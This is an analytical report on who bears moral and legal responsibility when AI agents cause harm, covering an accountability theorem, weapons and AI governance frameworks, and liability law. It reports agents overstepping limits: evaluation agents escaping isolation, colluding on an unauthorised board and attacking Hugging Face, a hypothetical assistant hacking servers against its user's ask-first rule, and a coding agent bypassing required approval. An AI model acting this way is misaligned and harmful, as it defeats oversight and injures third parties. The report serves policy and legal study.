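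Adding a second agent as a check had mixed results. In one case, an agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked suspicious, and the two agreed to be more careful. In another, two agents rightly doubted a message claiming that somebody had taken over their owner's account, but they settled it by messaging that same account and then reassured each other. Two agents that make the same mistake are no safer than one, and their agreement may persuade a human overseer that somebody has already checked.

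### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents in that experiment were few enough for people to know by name. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

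This matters for the tracing condition, which requires somebody who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. People at OpenAI could hardly deny that the evaluation was theirs. But anyone who believed the agents were isolated misunderstood the most important fact about the system, because what they took for 1,200 separate runs was closer to a group whose members could affect one another. The tracing condition was probably met if it only requires that somebody could have understood this by checking whether the isolation worked, but probably not if somebody had to actually understand it.

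Finding the people responsible afterwards was easier, but not quick. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably done it. So for several days Hugging Face knew about the attack while OpenAI apparently didn't know its own agents were involved. The records were also enormous. Someone reading one message or file a minute for 40 hours a week would need about seven months to get through 70,000.

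Working out how much each of the 700 agents contributed would be hopeless, but Hugging Face can know whom to question without doing that or reading everything. All the agents belonged to one company, which had set the task, built the isolation that failed and decided how closely to watch them. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them, which suggests also questioning the people who designed the scoring.

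The case would be much harder if the 700 agents had belonged to 700 different owners. Each owner could truthfully say that the attack would have happened without their agent. Owners might still have to answer for letting their agents join in, but Hugging Face would first need to find them, and no single company would have the full record.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) claims to prove that beyond a certain level of autonomy, there is no acceptable way to assign responsibility to individuals. The theorem applies to groups of people and AI agents that contain a mixed loop, in which influence runs from a person through at least one AI agent and back to that person. For example, a doctor's notes might go to a diagnostic model, which informs a treatment model, which then advises the doctor.

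The theorem depends on two measures of autonomy, both between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that an agent does something outside the range its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the proportion of the uncertainty about an agent's beliefs that remains once you know the supervisor's beliefs. Compound autonomy is the product of the two. In the paper's medical example, the diagnostic model has an executive autonomy of 0.30 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.85, so its compound autonomy is 0.255. The treatment model's is 0.175. The theorem uses the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in mixed loops, which is 0.175 in this example.

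Tibebu and Shemtaga make three assumptions about how such groups behave:

- Each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of a policy aligned with its supervisor and a policy of its own, weighted by its executive autonomy.
- A party can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if it has some causal effect on it.
- The influence running round a loop settles down to a single stable result.

They then set four conditions, or axioms, for a legitimate division of responsibility:

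1. **Attributability.** Only a party with a causal effect on an outcome can bear responsibility for it.
2. **Foreseeability.** A party's share can't exceed the probability with which it could foresee that type of outcome, given what it did and knew.
3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one party's share must reach some minimum.
4. **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1.

Let *A* be the lowest compound autonomy and *n* the number of members in the smallest mixed loop. The proof goes like this:

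1. The loop produces some outcome that only its members affect. By attributability, nobody else can bear responsibility for it.
2. To foresee this outcome, each member must predict an AI agent that acts partly on information the member doesn't have. So no member can foresee it with a probability above 1 − *A*.
3. By the foreseeability axiom, no member's share can exceed 1 − *A*, so all the shares together come to at most *n*(1 − *A*).
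4. Completeness requires a total of 1. This is impossible if *n*(1 − *A*) < 1, which is the same as *A* > 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold 1 − 1/*n* is called the Accountability Horizon. With three members it is about 0.667. The medical example is far below it, since the total can reach 3 × 0.825 = 2.475, well over the required 1. In an invented trading firm whose loop also has three members, *A* is 0.621 and the total can reach 1.137. If the firm gave its agents slightly more freedom, raising *A* to 0.700, the total could reach only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility would belong to nobody. On this account, more audits would help only if they also made the agents less autonomous.

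### Do the theorem's assumptions hold?

The last step of the proof is simple arithmetic and is correct. The trouble is in what comes before it.

Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed amount to divide, a view that Zimmerman, Kiener, and Baum and colleagues reject. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume it in their definitions as well as their axioms, because they define an assignment of responsibility as a probability distribution, whose parts always add up to 1. They acknowledge that the impossibility comes from this requirement and suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions instead. It would be simpler to drop the requirement that the parts reach a particular total. If three people are each to blame to some degree, a total of 0.9 then doesn't mean that a tenth of the responsibility is missing.

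They defend completeness partly by citing joint and several liability. But that doctrine counts against their view, because when two defendants are each liable for a whole loss, their liabilities add up to twice that loss.

The foreseeability axiom has strange results even without AI. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1% chance of hitting a parked car on the way home, and hits one. The axiom limits the driver's share of responsibility to 1%. Nobody else was likely to foresee the crash any better, so most of the responsibility can't be assigned to anyone. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that acceptable assignments always exist below their threshold and in groups without loops, but this case has no acceptable assignment even though it has no loop. Their proof of that half of the result assumes that the parties' chances of foreseeing an outcome add up to at least 1. So they haven't shown that a sharp boundary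 separates groups where responsibility can be acceptably assigned from groups where it can't. Their tests on 3,000 randomly generated groups don't show this either because, as they say, the tests only check that the model is consistent with itself.

Kiener would reject the axiom for another reason, since strict moral answerability doesn't depend on foreseeing the harm and is all-or-nothing.

The proof also does not adequately justify its step from predicting an agent's actions to predicting an outcome. Someone might have no idea which of a thousand websites an agent will try to enter and still be almost certain that it will try to enter one. The theorem is supposed to be about types of outcome, and people can often foresee a type of harm much better than the steps that lead to it. The limit of 1 − *A* would be more plausible for one exact sequence of actions, but a person can be at fault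 without having foreseen the exact sequence.

The assumption that foresight and causal influence always go together is also false, since a weather forecaster can predict a storm without causing it. It also creates a problem for Tibebu and Shemtaga's own concession that the impossibility disappears in relational traditions such as Ubuntu or Confucian ethics, where it might be enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. If people outside the loop have no causal effect, the assumption implies that they have no foresight either, so the foreseeability axiom still limits their share of responsibility to zero. Avoiding the impossibility in a relational theory would therefore require rejecting that axiom as well.

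Even when a group satisfies all four axioms, the people it harms may have nobody to hold accountable, because AI agents as well as humans can be assigned shares of responsibility. In the medical example, two of the loop's three members are AI models, so dividing responsibility for a patient's death in proportion to foresight could give them most of it. The family could hardly get an answer or compensation from either model.

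The theorem also requires a mixed loop of humans and agents, which makes it a poor fit for the largest real case, the 1,200 agents at OpenAI that were passing messages to one another. Unless a person was also reading and replying, that loop contained no human and the theorem does not apply.

The first step, which excludes everyone outside the loop, matters most for responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that an outsider's action doesn't change the equations describing how the members behave, and so can't affect the outcome. But an outsider can change what goes into those equations, just as someone can warm a room by turning up the thermostat without rewiring it. Outsiders also wrote the equations, in effect, when a developer trained the trading agents and a manager decided to connect them to one another and to the market. The model takes those decisions as given, so the manager gets no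 share of the responsibility, although a regulator would probably want to question the manager first.

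## How do governance frameworks use human control to assign responsibility?

A regulator can hold the trading firm's manager accountable only if a rule gave the manager a duty. Governments, international bodies and volunteer software projects have been writing such rules for AI. Most require people to have some control over a system and state that people remain responsible for what it does. Fewer explain why that control makes those particular people responsible.

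### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. That November, its paper *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* set out what control over an individual attack involves. The people who plan and launch the attack need enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. An operator has to take a positive step to start the attack. The people who weigh the information and launch the attack have to be accountable for the outcome.

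Article 36 therefore made accountability part of the definition of control. A government can use this definition as a checklist when deciding whether to use a weapon. But the definition can't support the claim that control produces accountability, because the government would have to establish who was accountable before it could say that anyone had control.

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since accountability can't pass to machines. Another is that there should be a responsible chain of human command and control.

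This argument rules out only the machine as the responsible party. It leaves open how responsibility is divided among the soldier who launched the weapon, the general who ordered its use and the engineers who built it. The principles refer to accountability for both developing and using weapons, without specifying who bears which part. They also don't require any particular degree of control. Their term "human-machine interaction" could describe almost any arrangement.

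### Does responsibility need control, or the other way round?

The convention's Group of Governmental Experts has since moved closer to requiring control. One of its drafts, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked delegates whether people could exercise this control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. Roorda and Wood would say that they could.

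At the group's last session, in September 2026, the chair also explained which weapons the text covers. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which isn't an official record, coverage depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of its intended use. A weapon seems to fall outside the text if the people planning an attack have picked the specific group of targets, such as one enemy formation. The text applies if they name only a class of targets and the weapon chooses among them. Wood's anti-tank weapon would therefore be covered, however carefully its commander restricted where it could go.

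Campaigners have connected control to responsibility most directly. In its *Statement on Box V* (March 2026), Stop Killer Robots told the experts that meaningful responsibility and accountability "can only be possible" with meaningful human control. This claim is roughly right about blame for what a weapon does, but too strong about answerability, because people can owe an explanation for a harm they couldn't control, as Kiener's lorry driver does.

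One delegation argued more modestly, according to another automatic United Nations transcript, that the text should keep human control because states would need that control to determine who was legally responsible if a weapon's use broke the laws of war. Good records of who decided what might solve much of this problem of evidence.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, starts from responsibility instead. KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026) quotes ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds as saying that "the commander remains responsible" for making sure that force is lawful, and that nobody can hold a machine accountable. Hinds was talking about a duty that commanders have before an attack. They can't fulfil it with a weapon whose effects they can't predict or limit, so they need control. Her position is therefore compatible with that of Stop Killer Robots,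 even though commanders have this duty whether or not they have control.

This argument is better than inferring responsibility from control, because it explains why commanders should have control without implying that anyone with some control is to blame for the result. It also supports one of the ICRC's main demands, a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

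The United States prefers the word "judgment" to "control". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people have to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but don't have to control it manually. The weapon may then select and attack targets by itself. The primer also quotes a 2018 government paper that says the appropriate level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. The Arms Control Association criticised the department for revising the directive in 2023 without clarifying the phrase.

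Other parts of the directive are more definite. The military must test weapons in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Some systems are exempt, including some supervised ones that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the need is urgent.

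These rules give real control to people who can change or reject a weapon, but the directive is vaguer about responsibility. People who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Under the department's AI principles, which the directive repeats, personnel will also exercise judgment and care "while remaining responsible" for developing, deploying and using AI. The word "while" leaves it unclear whether they are responsible because they exercise judgment or regardless of how much they can exercise. The directive also doesn't settle how much an operator should answer for if officials approved a weapon after overestimating it.

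It also excludes cyber capabilities. A military agent that broke into computer networks, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, would fall outside it.

President Trump ordered an updated directive in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), but the 2023 version still appeared to be in force in early December. The military has also revised its doctrine on choosing targets. In the new version, it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and expects AI to speed up attacks, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

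Someone who monitors a very fast system may have the authority to stop it but not enough time to do so. Under Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' ordering, that person should bear less responsibility than whoever decided how fast it would run. Under the directive's wording, the department could call the monitor's role appropriate and still say the monitor remained responsible.

Developers can also lose control to the military. AP describes a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons, while the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, insisted that the contract allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Without a restriction like the one Anthropic wanted, a developer has little say over each use, though it can still decide whether to sell.

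### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026. It contained elements for an instrument on autonomous weapons but left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report.

Most governments wanted a treaty. In October, 163 states had voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained (The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*). But the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.

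Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, and about 100 countries supported such rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The ICRC wanted a treaty to ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. In August the ICRC (2026) had called the experts' elements a sufficient basis for negotiations in 2027. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups asked for a one-year deadline and warned that these weapons could erode accountability for breaches of the law.

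Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the role of observers. The United States, which has previously argued that automated targeting can reduce civilian casualties, proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. Press accounts disagree about some other countries' positions. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* listed France and Germany among the supporters of a binding treaty, while Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* listed them among its opponents.

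Early on 21 November the parties gave the experts two more years. The group will develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reported. The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible.

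States arguing over a treaty also disagree about what "control" will mean. In September, Turkey's delegate accepted the experts' text on the understanding that its references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. On that reading, a commander who used a poorly controlled weapon would be responsible only for breaking existing law, such as by failing to take precautions to protect civilians. Supporters of a treaty want the same words to impose further duties. States reached consensus in September partly because they could read the text differently.

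### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides human oversight duties between developers and deployers. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring software that scores video interviews. The developer has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers should be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, interpret its results, overrule them and stop the system.

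Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, in this example the employer. The employer must follow the developer's instructions and appoint overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. So the developer must give a hiring manager a way to overrule a score, and the employer must make sure she knows how to use it and is allowed to.

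The Act presents oversight as a way to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It places the main duties on the two organisations, and it avoids the mistake of holding the hiring manager responsible for every score just because she could have overruled it. Article 86 also lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions demand an explanation from the deployer, which resembles answerability in Kiener's sense.

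Manita and Amari (2026) note in *Regulating the Machine Contributor* that the Act doesn't define the difference between meaningful oversight and rubber-stamping. If the manager must get through 500 applications in a day, her employer has arguably failed to support her, but "support" is vague and the employer may disagree.

Agents cause a further difficulty because, as Baum and colleagues point out, regimes such as Article 14 rely on models of oversight in which a person can step in at identifiable points, which an agent's work often lacks. They consider setting limits beforehand arguably compatible with the Article. This seems right if the overseer keeps revising the limits and the agent stops when it reaches one of its triggers. Limits that somebody set before launch and never reviewed wouldn't amount to oversight during use.

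Many agents won't be high-risk, and the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh might therefore have no duties under Article 26. Only a person or an organisation can be a deployer under the Act, so the practical problem is finding the person who ran the agent and showing that the use wasn't personal. Manita and Amari instead suggest that the Act can't handle cases in which an autonomous agent is itself the deployer.

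The duties for high-risk systems also haven't taken effect yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the duties take effect, Article 26 doesn't require an employer who appoints an overseer to give her the authority to do the job.

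### Singapore and UNESCO

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and data before running it, to test and monitor it, and to train the people who use it. It also advises them to decide which actions need human approval, such as payments and other steps that are hard to reverse, and to divide responsibilities among their own staff and their suppliers.

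The framework calls this making humans "meaningfully accountable", and approval checkpoints are a large part of it. Checkpoints alone would be a weak basis for accountability, for the same reason that the professor couldn't usefully approve 40 emails an hour. But the framework also warns that people may trust an agent too much, and recommends checking whether human oversight works. Since managers decide what the agent can access, much of the responsibility should fall on them.

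A company could adopt the checkpoints and skip everything else, because nobody enforces the framework. It could also misuse the advice about users by publishing a warning and then blaming anyone who didn't read it. Singapore covers compensation in a separate discussion paper on liability.

The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which UNESCO's 193 member states adopted, is much more general. It asks governments to make sure they can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity. It also opposes legal personality for AI systems, a position that would rule out some of the arrangements Leibo and colleagues propose.

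If this is a request to legislators, they can partly meet it. They can always make some company legally liable for a harm, but they can't make someone who did nothing wrong blameworthy.

UNESCO's Recommendation allows people to hand over control to AI systems in limited contexts, though as a rule not over life and death, and treats the decision to hand it over as a human one. Similarly, a person who tosses a coin to make a decision can't blame the coin. This is a good reason to hold responsible whoever chose to rely on the system, but a poor one for blaming an employee whose manager told her to use it. The Recommendation partly allows for this by making responsibility depend on each party's role, but it doesn't specify how much responsibility each role carries.

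### Rules for open-source contributors

In open-source software, anyone can propose a change to a program, and maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide whether to accept it. The rules traditionally assume that a person proposed the change and can say where the code came from. Manita and Amari compared how six organisations have adapted their rules to AI.

The agent that attacked Shambaugh submitted code to Matplotlib on 9 February 2026 and to SymPy, an algebra library, two days later. Matplotlib's policy already banned autonomous agents, so Shambaugh could close the submission without deciding who was responsible for it. SymPy's policy made people responsible for code they had written with AI tools, so it depended on there being such a person. SymPy members complained on the project's mailing list that no human would take responsibility for what the agent did.

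The person who started the agent was anonymous and hadn't reviewed the code or vouched for it, so in practice SymPy's rule had nobody to apply to. This gap is real, but Jassem Manita is not a neutral judge of the policy because he proposed an amendment, which SymPy hadn't adopted by May.

LLVM, a project that makes tools for building software, requires contributors to read and review everything a language model wrote before they ask anyone else to. Contributors are "fully accountable" for the result and should be able to answer reviewers' questions about it. Manita and Amari consider this stricter than Article 14, which requires that people be capable of oversight but not that they demonstrate their understanding. They have a point, but LLVM's rule is much easier to follow. A contributor can take a week to understand one piece of code, or decide not to submit it, whereas a hiring manager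 usually has to deal with whatever the software sends her.

The Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation focus on copyright and licences. Apache recommended in 2023 that contributors label AI-generated code, and OpenInfra, a foundation for cloud software, later required such labels. Reviewers can learn from a label where the code came from, but labelling doesn't ensure that anyone can explain the code.

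Manita and Amari scored each policy from 0 to 5 on six topics. LLVM came first with 20 points out of 30, and the Linux Foundation came last with 7. The totals are a poor guide to responsibility because licensing counts as much as responsibility does. On responsibility, LLVM and Matplotlib scored 4, OpenInfra scored 3 and the others scored 2.

Someone also has to check the agents' work, and AI has made code much easier to produce but not to review. Manita and Amari found no regulatory framework that addresses the reviewers' workload. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, closed their programme of rewards for reporting security flaws in February 2026 because low-quality AI reports had overwhelmed them. If a project relies on its reviewers to catch every mistake an agent makes, unpaid volunteers become the agent's overseers. Matplotlib's ban spares its reviewers this work, but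 it couldn't stop the agent from attacking Shambaugh on the agent's own website, and a banned owner can open another account.

### Which frameworks match responsibility to control?

| Framework | Control it requires, and from whom | Who is responsible | How it connects the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Planners have enough information and an operator starts each attack | Those who assess and launch the attack | Includes accountability in the definition of control |
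| Guiding principles (2019) | Human-machine interaction and a human chain of command | Humans, with no division among them | Argues that machines can't be accountable |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate" judgment; senior officials approve most autonomous weapons | Military personnel who develop, deploy or use AI | Asserts the link |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The developer makes oversight possible; the deployer appoints capable overseers | Developer and deployer, each for its own duties | Justifies oversight by the risks it reduces |
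| Singapore's agentic framework (2026) | The organisation limits the agent and sets points for human approval | Managers, staff, suppliers and users, by role | Treats approval and assigned duties as a basis for accountability |
| UNESCO's Recommendation (2021) | Humans decide when to hand over control | People and legal entities, by role | Treats handing over control as a human choice |
| LLVM's policy | The contributor reviews all AI-written code before submitting it | The contributor | Asserts the link, but the review gives it a basis |
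| Matplotlib's policy | The contributor understands the change; autonomous agents can't contribute | The contributor | Refuses work that has no human behind it |
| SymPy's policy | The contributor understands AI-written code | The contributor | Assumes that there is a human contributor |

Of these frameworks, the EU AI Act as written best matches responsibility to control, because it gives duties to the organisations that design the system and decide how people will oversee it. An employer could still state in its own policy that the hiring manager is responsible for every decision, and nothing in Articles 14 and 26 clearly forbids this. Singapore's framework distributes responsibility in a similar way, but organisations follow it voluntarily. LLVM's rule is fair because contributors control what they submit. Matplotlib's rule avoids holding people responsible for work they don't control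 by refusing work when nobody has that control.

The guiding principles and the US directive are more likely to place responsibility on the nearest overseer. Both allow a government to say that a human remained responsible without showing that the person could have prevented the harm. The directive's reviews and tests reduce this risk, but they take place long before an attack. After a mistake, the operator will be much easier to identify than the officials who approved the weapon.

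The Tempe crash shows why the wording matters. A rule like Article 26 would have required Uber to give Rafaela Vasquez the support she needed to supervise the car, perhaps including a second employee. Uber would have had no added duties under a rule that only kept operators responsible, and prosecutors could still have charged Vasquez.

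## Who is legally liable when an AI agent causes harm no one intended?

Rules such as Article 26 of the EU AI Act require companies to take steps before anything goes wrong. After harm occurs, the injured party usually seeks compensation, and a prosecutor may seek a conviction. Nobody can sue or charge the AI agent, because it isn't a legal person. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," Aaron Rieke, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, said at a discussion in Washington, according to Keith (2026), in *Panel*.

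Legal liability does not always match blame. A court can sometimes make a company pay for harm even though it was careful, and a careless company may pay nothing because the victim can't prove what it did.

### A break-in to book a class

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarises discussions among more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company staff, and includes a detailed worked example. IMDA is the authority behind Singapore's framework for agents.

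Alice uses a personal assistant agent made by Company Y. She lets it read a document that contains her phone number and card details and is stored with a cloud provider, Z. Whenever she gives the agent a new task, she tells it to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get her details.

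The hack keeps Z's service down for longer, which costs Z money. The agent also accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it would normally have consulted Alice about something this serious, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

A member of the group described a real coding agent that needed the head of engineering's approval to release a fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way to release the fix without his approval.

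### Negligence

To win a negligence claim against Company Y, Z would have to show four things:

1. Y owed Z a duty to take care.
2. Y took less care than it should have.
3. This caused Z's loss.
4. The loss wasn't too remote, meaning that Y could reasonably have foreseen that type of harm.

It is not even certain that Y owes Z a duty of care, because Singapore's courts ask whether the two parties were closely enough connected, and Y may never have heard of Z. If Y owes Z a duty just because Y's agent could reach Z's servers, Y seems to owe one to everyone with a computer online. Some members of the group replied that companies with more control over where an agent goes should have its potential victims in mind. Baum and colleagues' account of standing supports a similar moral duty, but a court could accept that Y owes Z an explanation and still find no legal duty of care.

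The next question is what reasonable care would have required. IMDA answers it by looking at what each party controlled.

| Party | What reasonable care might include | Why it may not settle the case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclosing known weaknesses | It can't anticipate every use of a general-purpose model |
| Tool provider | A browser tool that works and perhaps blocks known harmful sites | The tool did exactly what the agent told it to |
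| Company Y | Testing for disobedience and illegal acts; giving users a way to approve actions | Nobody has settled how much testing is enough |
| Alice | Telling the agent to ask first; watching what it does | She did the first, and constant watching would defeat the agent's purpose |
| Z | Industry-standard security, and perhaps measures to keep agents out | It had the first, and may not have expected to need the second |

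Y looks like the best party to sue, because it chose to sell the public an agent that could do almost anything in a browser. But the group accepted that the break-in might have happened even though everyone listed in the table took reasonable care, in which case a negligence claim would fail.

Even if somebody was careless, Z has to prove that the carelessness caused the harm. Suppose Alice had forgotten her usual instruction. The agent's written reasoning suggests that this wouldn't have mattered, since the agent considered the instruction and overrode it. However, such reasoning isn't a reliable record of what produced an action. Better evidence would come from training data, logs and code that belong to other companies, and getting it through a lawsuit is slow and expensive. Some members thought courts could handle this as they do in other complicated cases, but others thought proof would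 be far harder here than in those cases.

Foreseeability is less of an obstacle to liability than it first seems, because courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the type of harm, not how it happened. In IMDA's example, a company that runs a trading agent can foresee that the agent will lose somebody money, though it may not foresee that the agent will steal from other people's accounts.

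The outcome therefore depends heavily on how a court describes the type of harm. If the type is "financial loss", almost everything is foreseeable and the test no longer limits liability. If it is "a cyberattack by a booking assistant", Y will probably avoid liability. "Exposure of personal data" seems a fairer description, and a company whose agent handles such data could hardly call that harm unforeseeable.

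The answer also changes over time. When the group finished its discussions in May 2026, a developer could still argue that hacking was an abnormal escalation for an assistant. Developers will find that harder to argue about anything they release after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Most of the group thought existing law could deal with many cases, despite the practical difficulties. The group included staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They weren't speaking for their employers, but those companies have an interest in who is held liable.

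### Product liability

Under product liability, the victim has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This would help with the class-booking agent, because it's much easier to argue that an assistant shouldn't commit crimes than to find out which engineer made a mistake.

The victim may first have to show that the agent is a product. A federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports. A U.S. Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Singapore's product liability rules are much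 narrower and don't cover losses caused by AI.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies only to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The directive makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person. They can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that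 defence.

But the directive covers only some kinds of damage. Individuals can claim for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use solely for work, and destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally. Financial loss or a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself.

So if the class-booking case happened in the EU, the directive would probably help none of the victims. Z can't claim because it is a company. The other customers lost money because the agent exposed their data, but it didn't destroy or corrupt that data. They would have had a much better case if it had deleted their family photographs.

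### Employee or instrument?

In law, an agent is normally a person who acts for a principal. Employers generally must pay for harm their employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. An AI assistant does similar work, so one might expect the same rule to apply to harm it causes.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The law firm Dickinson Wright thinks this counts against companies, because they can't argue that their own tool acted independently.

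Calling an AI agent an instrument seems to take away one of a company's excuses, but also the rule that would have made the company pay without being at fault. People aren't automatically liable for everything their tools do. If a well-maintained drill breaks and injures a passer-by, the passer-by usually has to prove that the user was careless or that the drill was defective. If a human employee had caused the injury, the employee's carelessness would be enough to make the employer liable.

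*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how Roman law allowed a slave to manage a fund and do business with it. The master was fully liable for transactions he had ordered, but liable for others only up to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues' proposal to give AI agents their own money has a similar structure.

Contracts are simpler. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows an "electronic agent" to make a contract that binds its user even if no human reviewed it. If Alice's agent had booked the class in the normal way, she would probably have had to pay for it.

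Mistakes in such contracts are harder to resolve. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about automated cryptocurrency trading, a glitch led a program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The buyer's side could have undone the trades if the seller had known about the mistake. The court looked at what the seller's programmer knew when he wrote the program, and upheld the trades. A dissenting judge asked whether any reasonable trader would have seen that something had gone badly wrong. That test looks better suited to AI agents, since nobody who builds one has any particular trade in mind. But it would make deals less certain, because traders would have to guess what a court would think reasonable.

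### Crimes that require intent

Criminal law depends more on what people intended and knew. Under Australian federal law, a person who causes unauthorised access to restricted data commits an offence if they intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised. A prosecution in the Medicare case looks difficult because there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI met either condition in June, and what the company learned in August can't create that intent retroactively.

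Australian law also allows a court to attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. The trial would then be largely about how OpenAI ran and supervised its agents, which is a better question than what the agent intended. But one intrusion doesn't prove that carelessness had become part of the company's culture, so a prosecutor would need more evidence.

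The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, poses a similar problem because it prohibits intentional access without authorisation. Victims who lose at least $5,000 can sue under it, but the intent requirement applies to them too. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and experts disagree about whether to rely on this law, the Federal Trade Commission or new legislation.

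Two lawsuits against OpenAI take different legal approaches. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued under California's computer-crime statute and unfair competition law. It says OpenAI can't avoid the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting the case. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under consumer protection law. That approach avoids much of the difficulty about intent, because the state can focus on what OpenAI told the public about its products.

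Speakers at the Washington discussion warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. They were right, because an agent may pursue a goal that its developer never wanted. But even without intent, criminal law can punish recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk.

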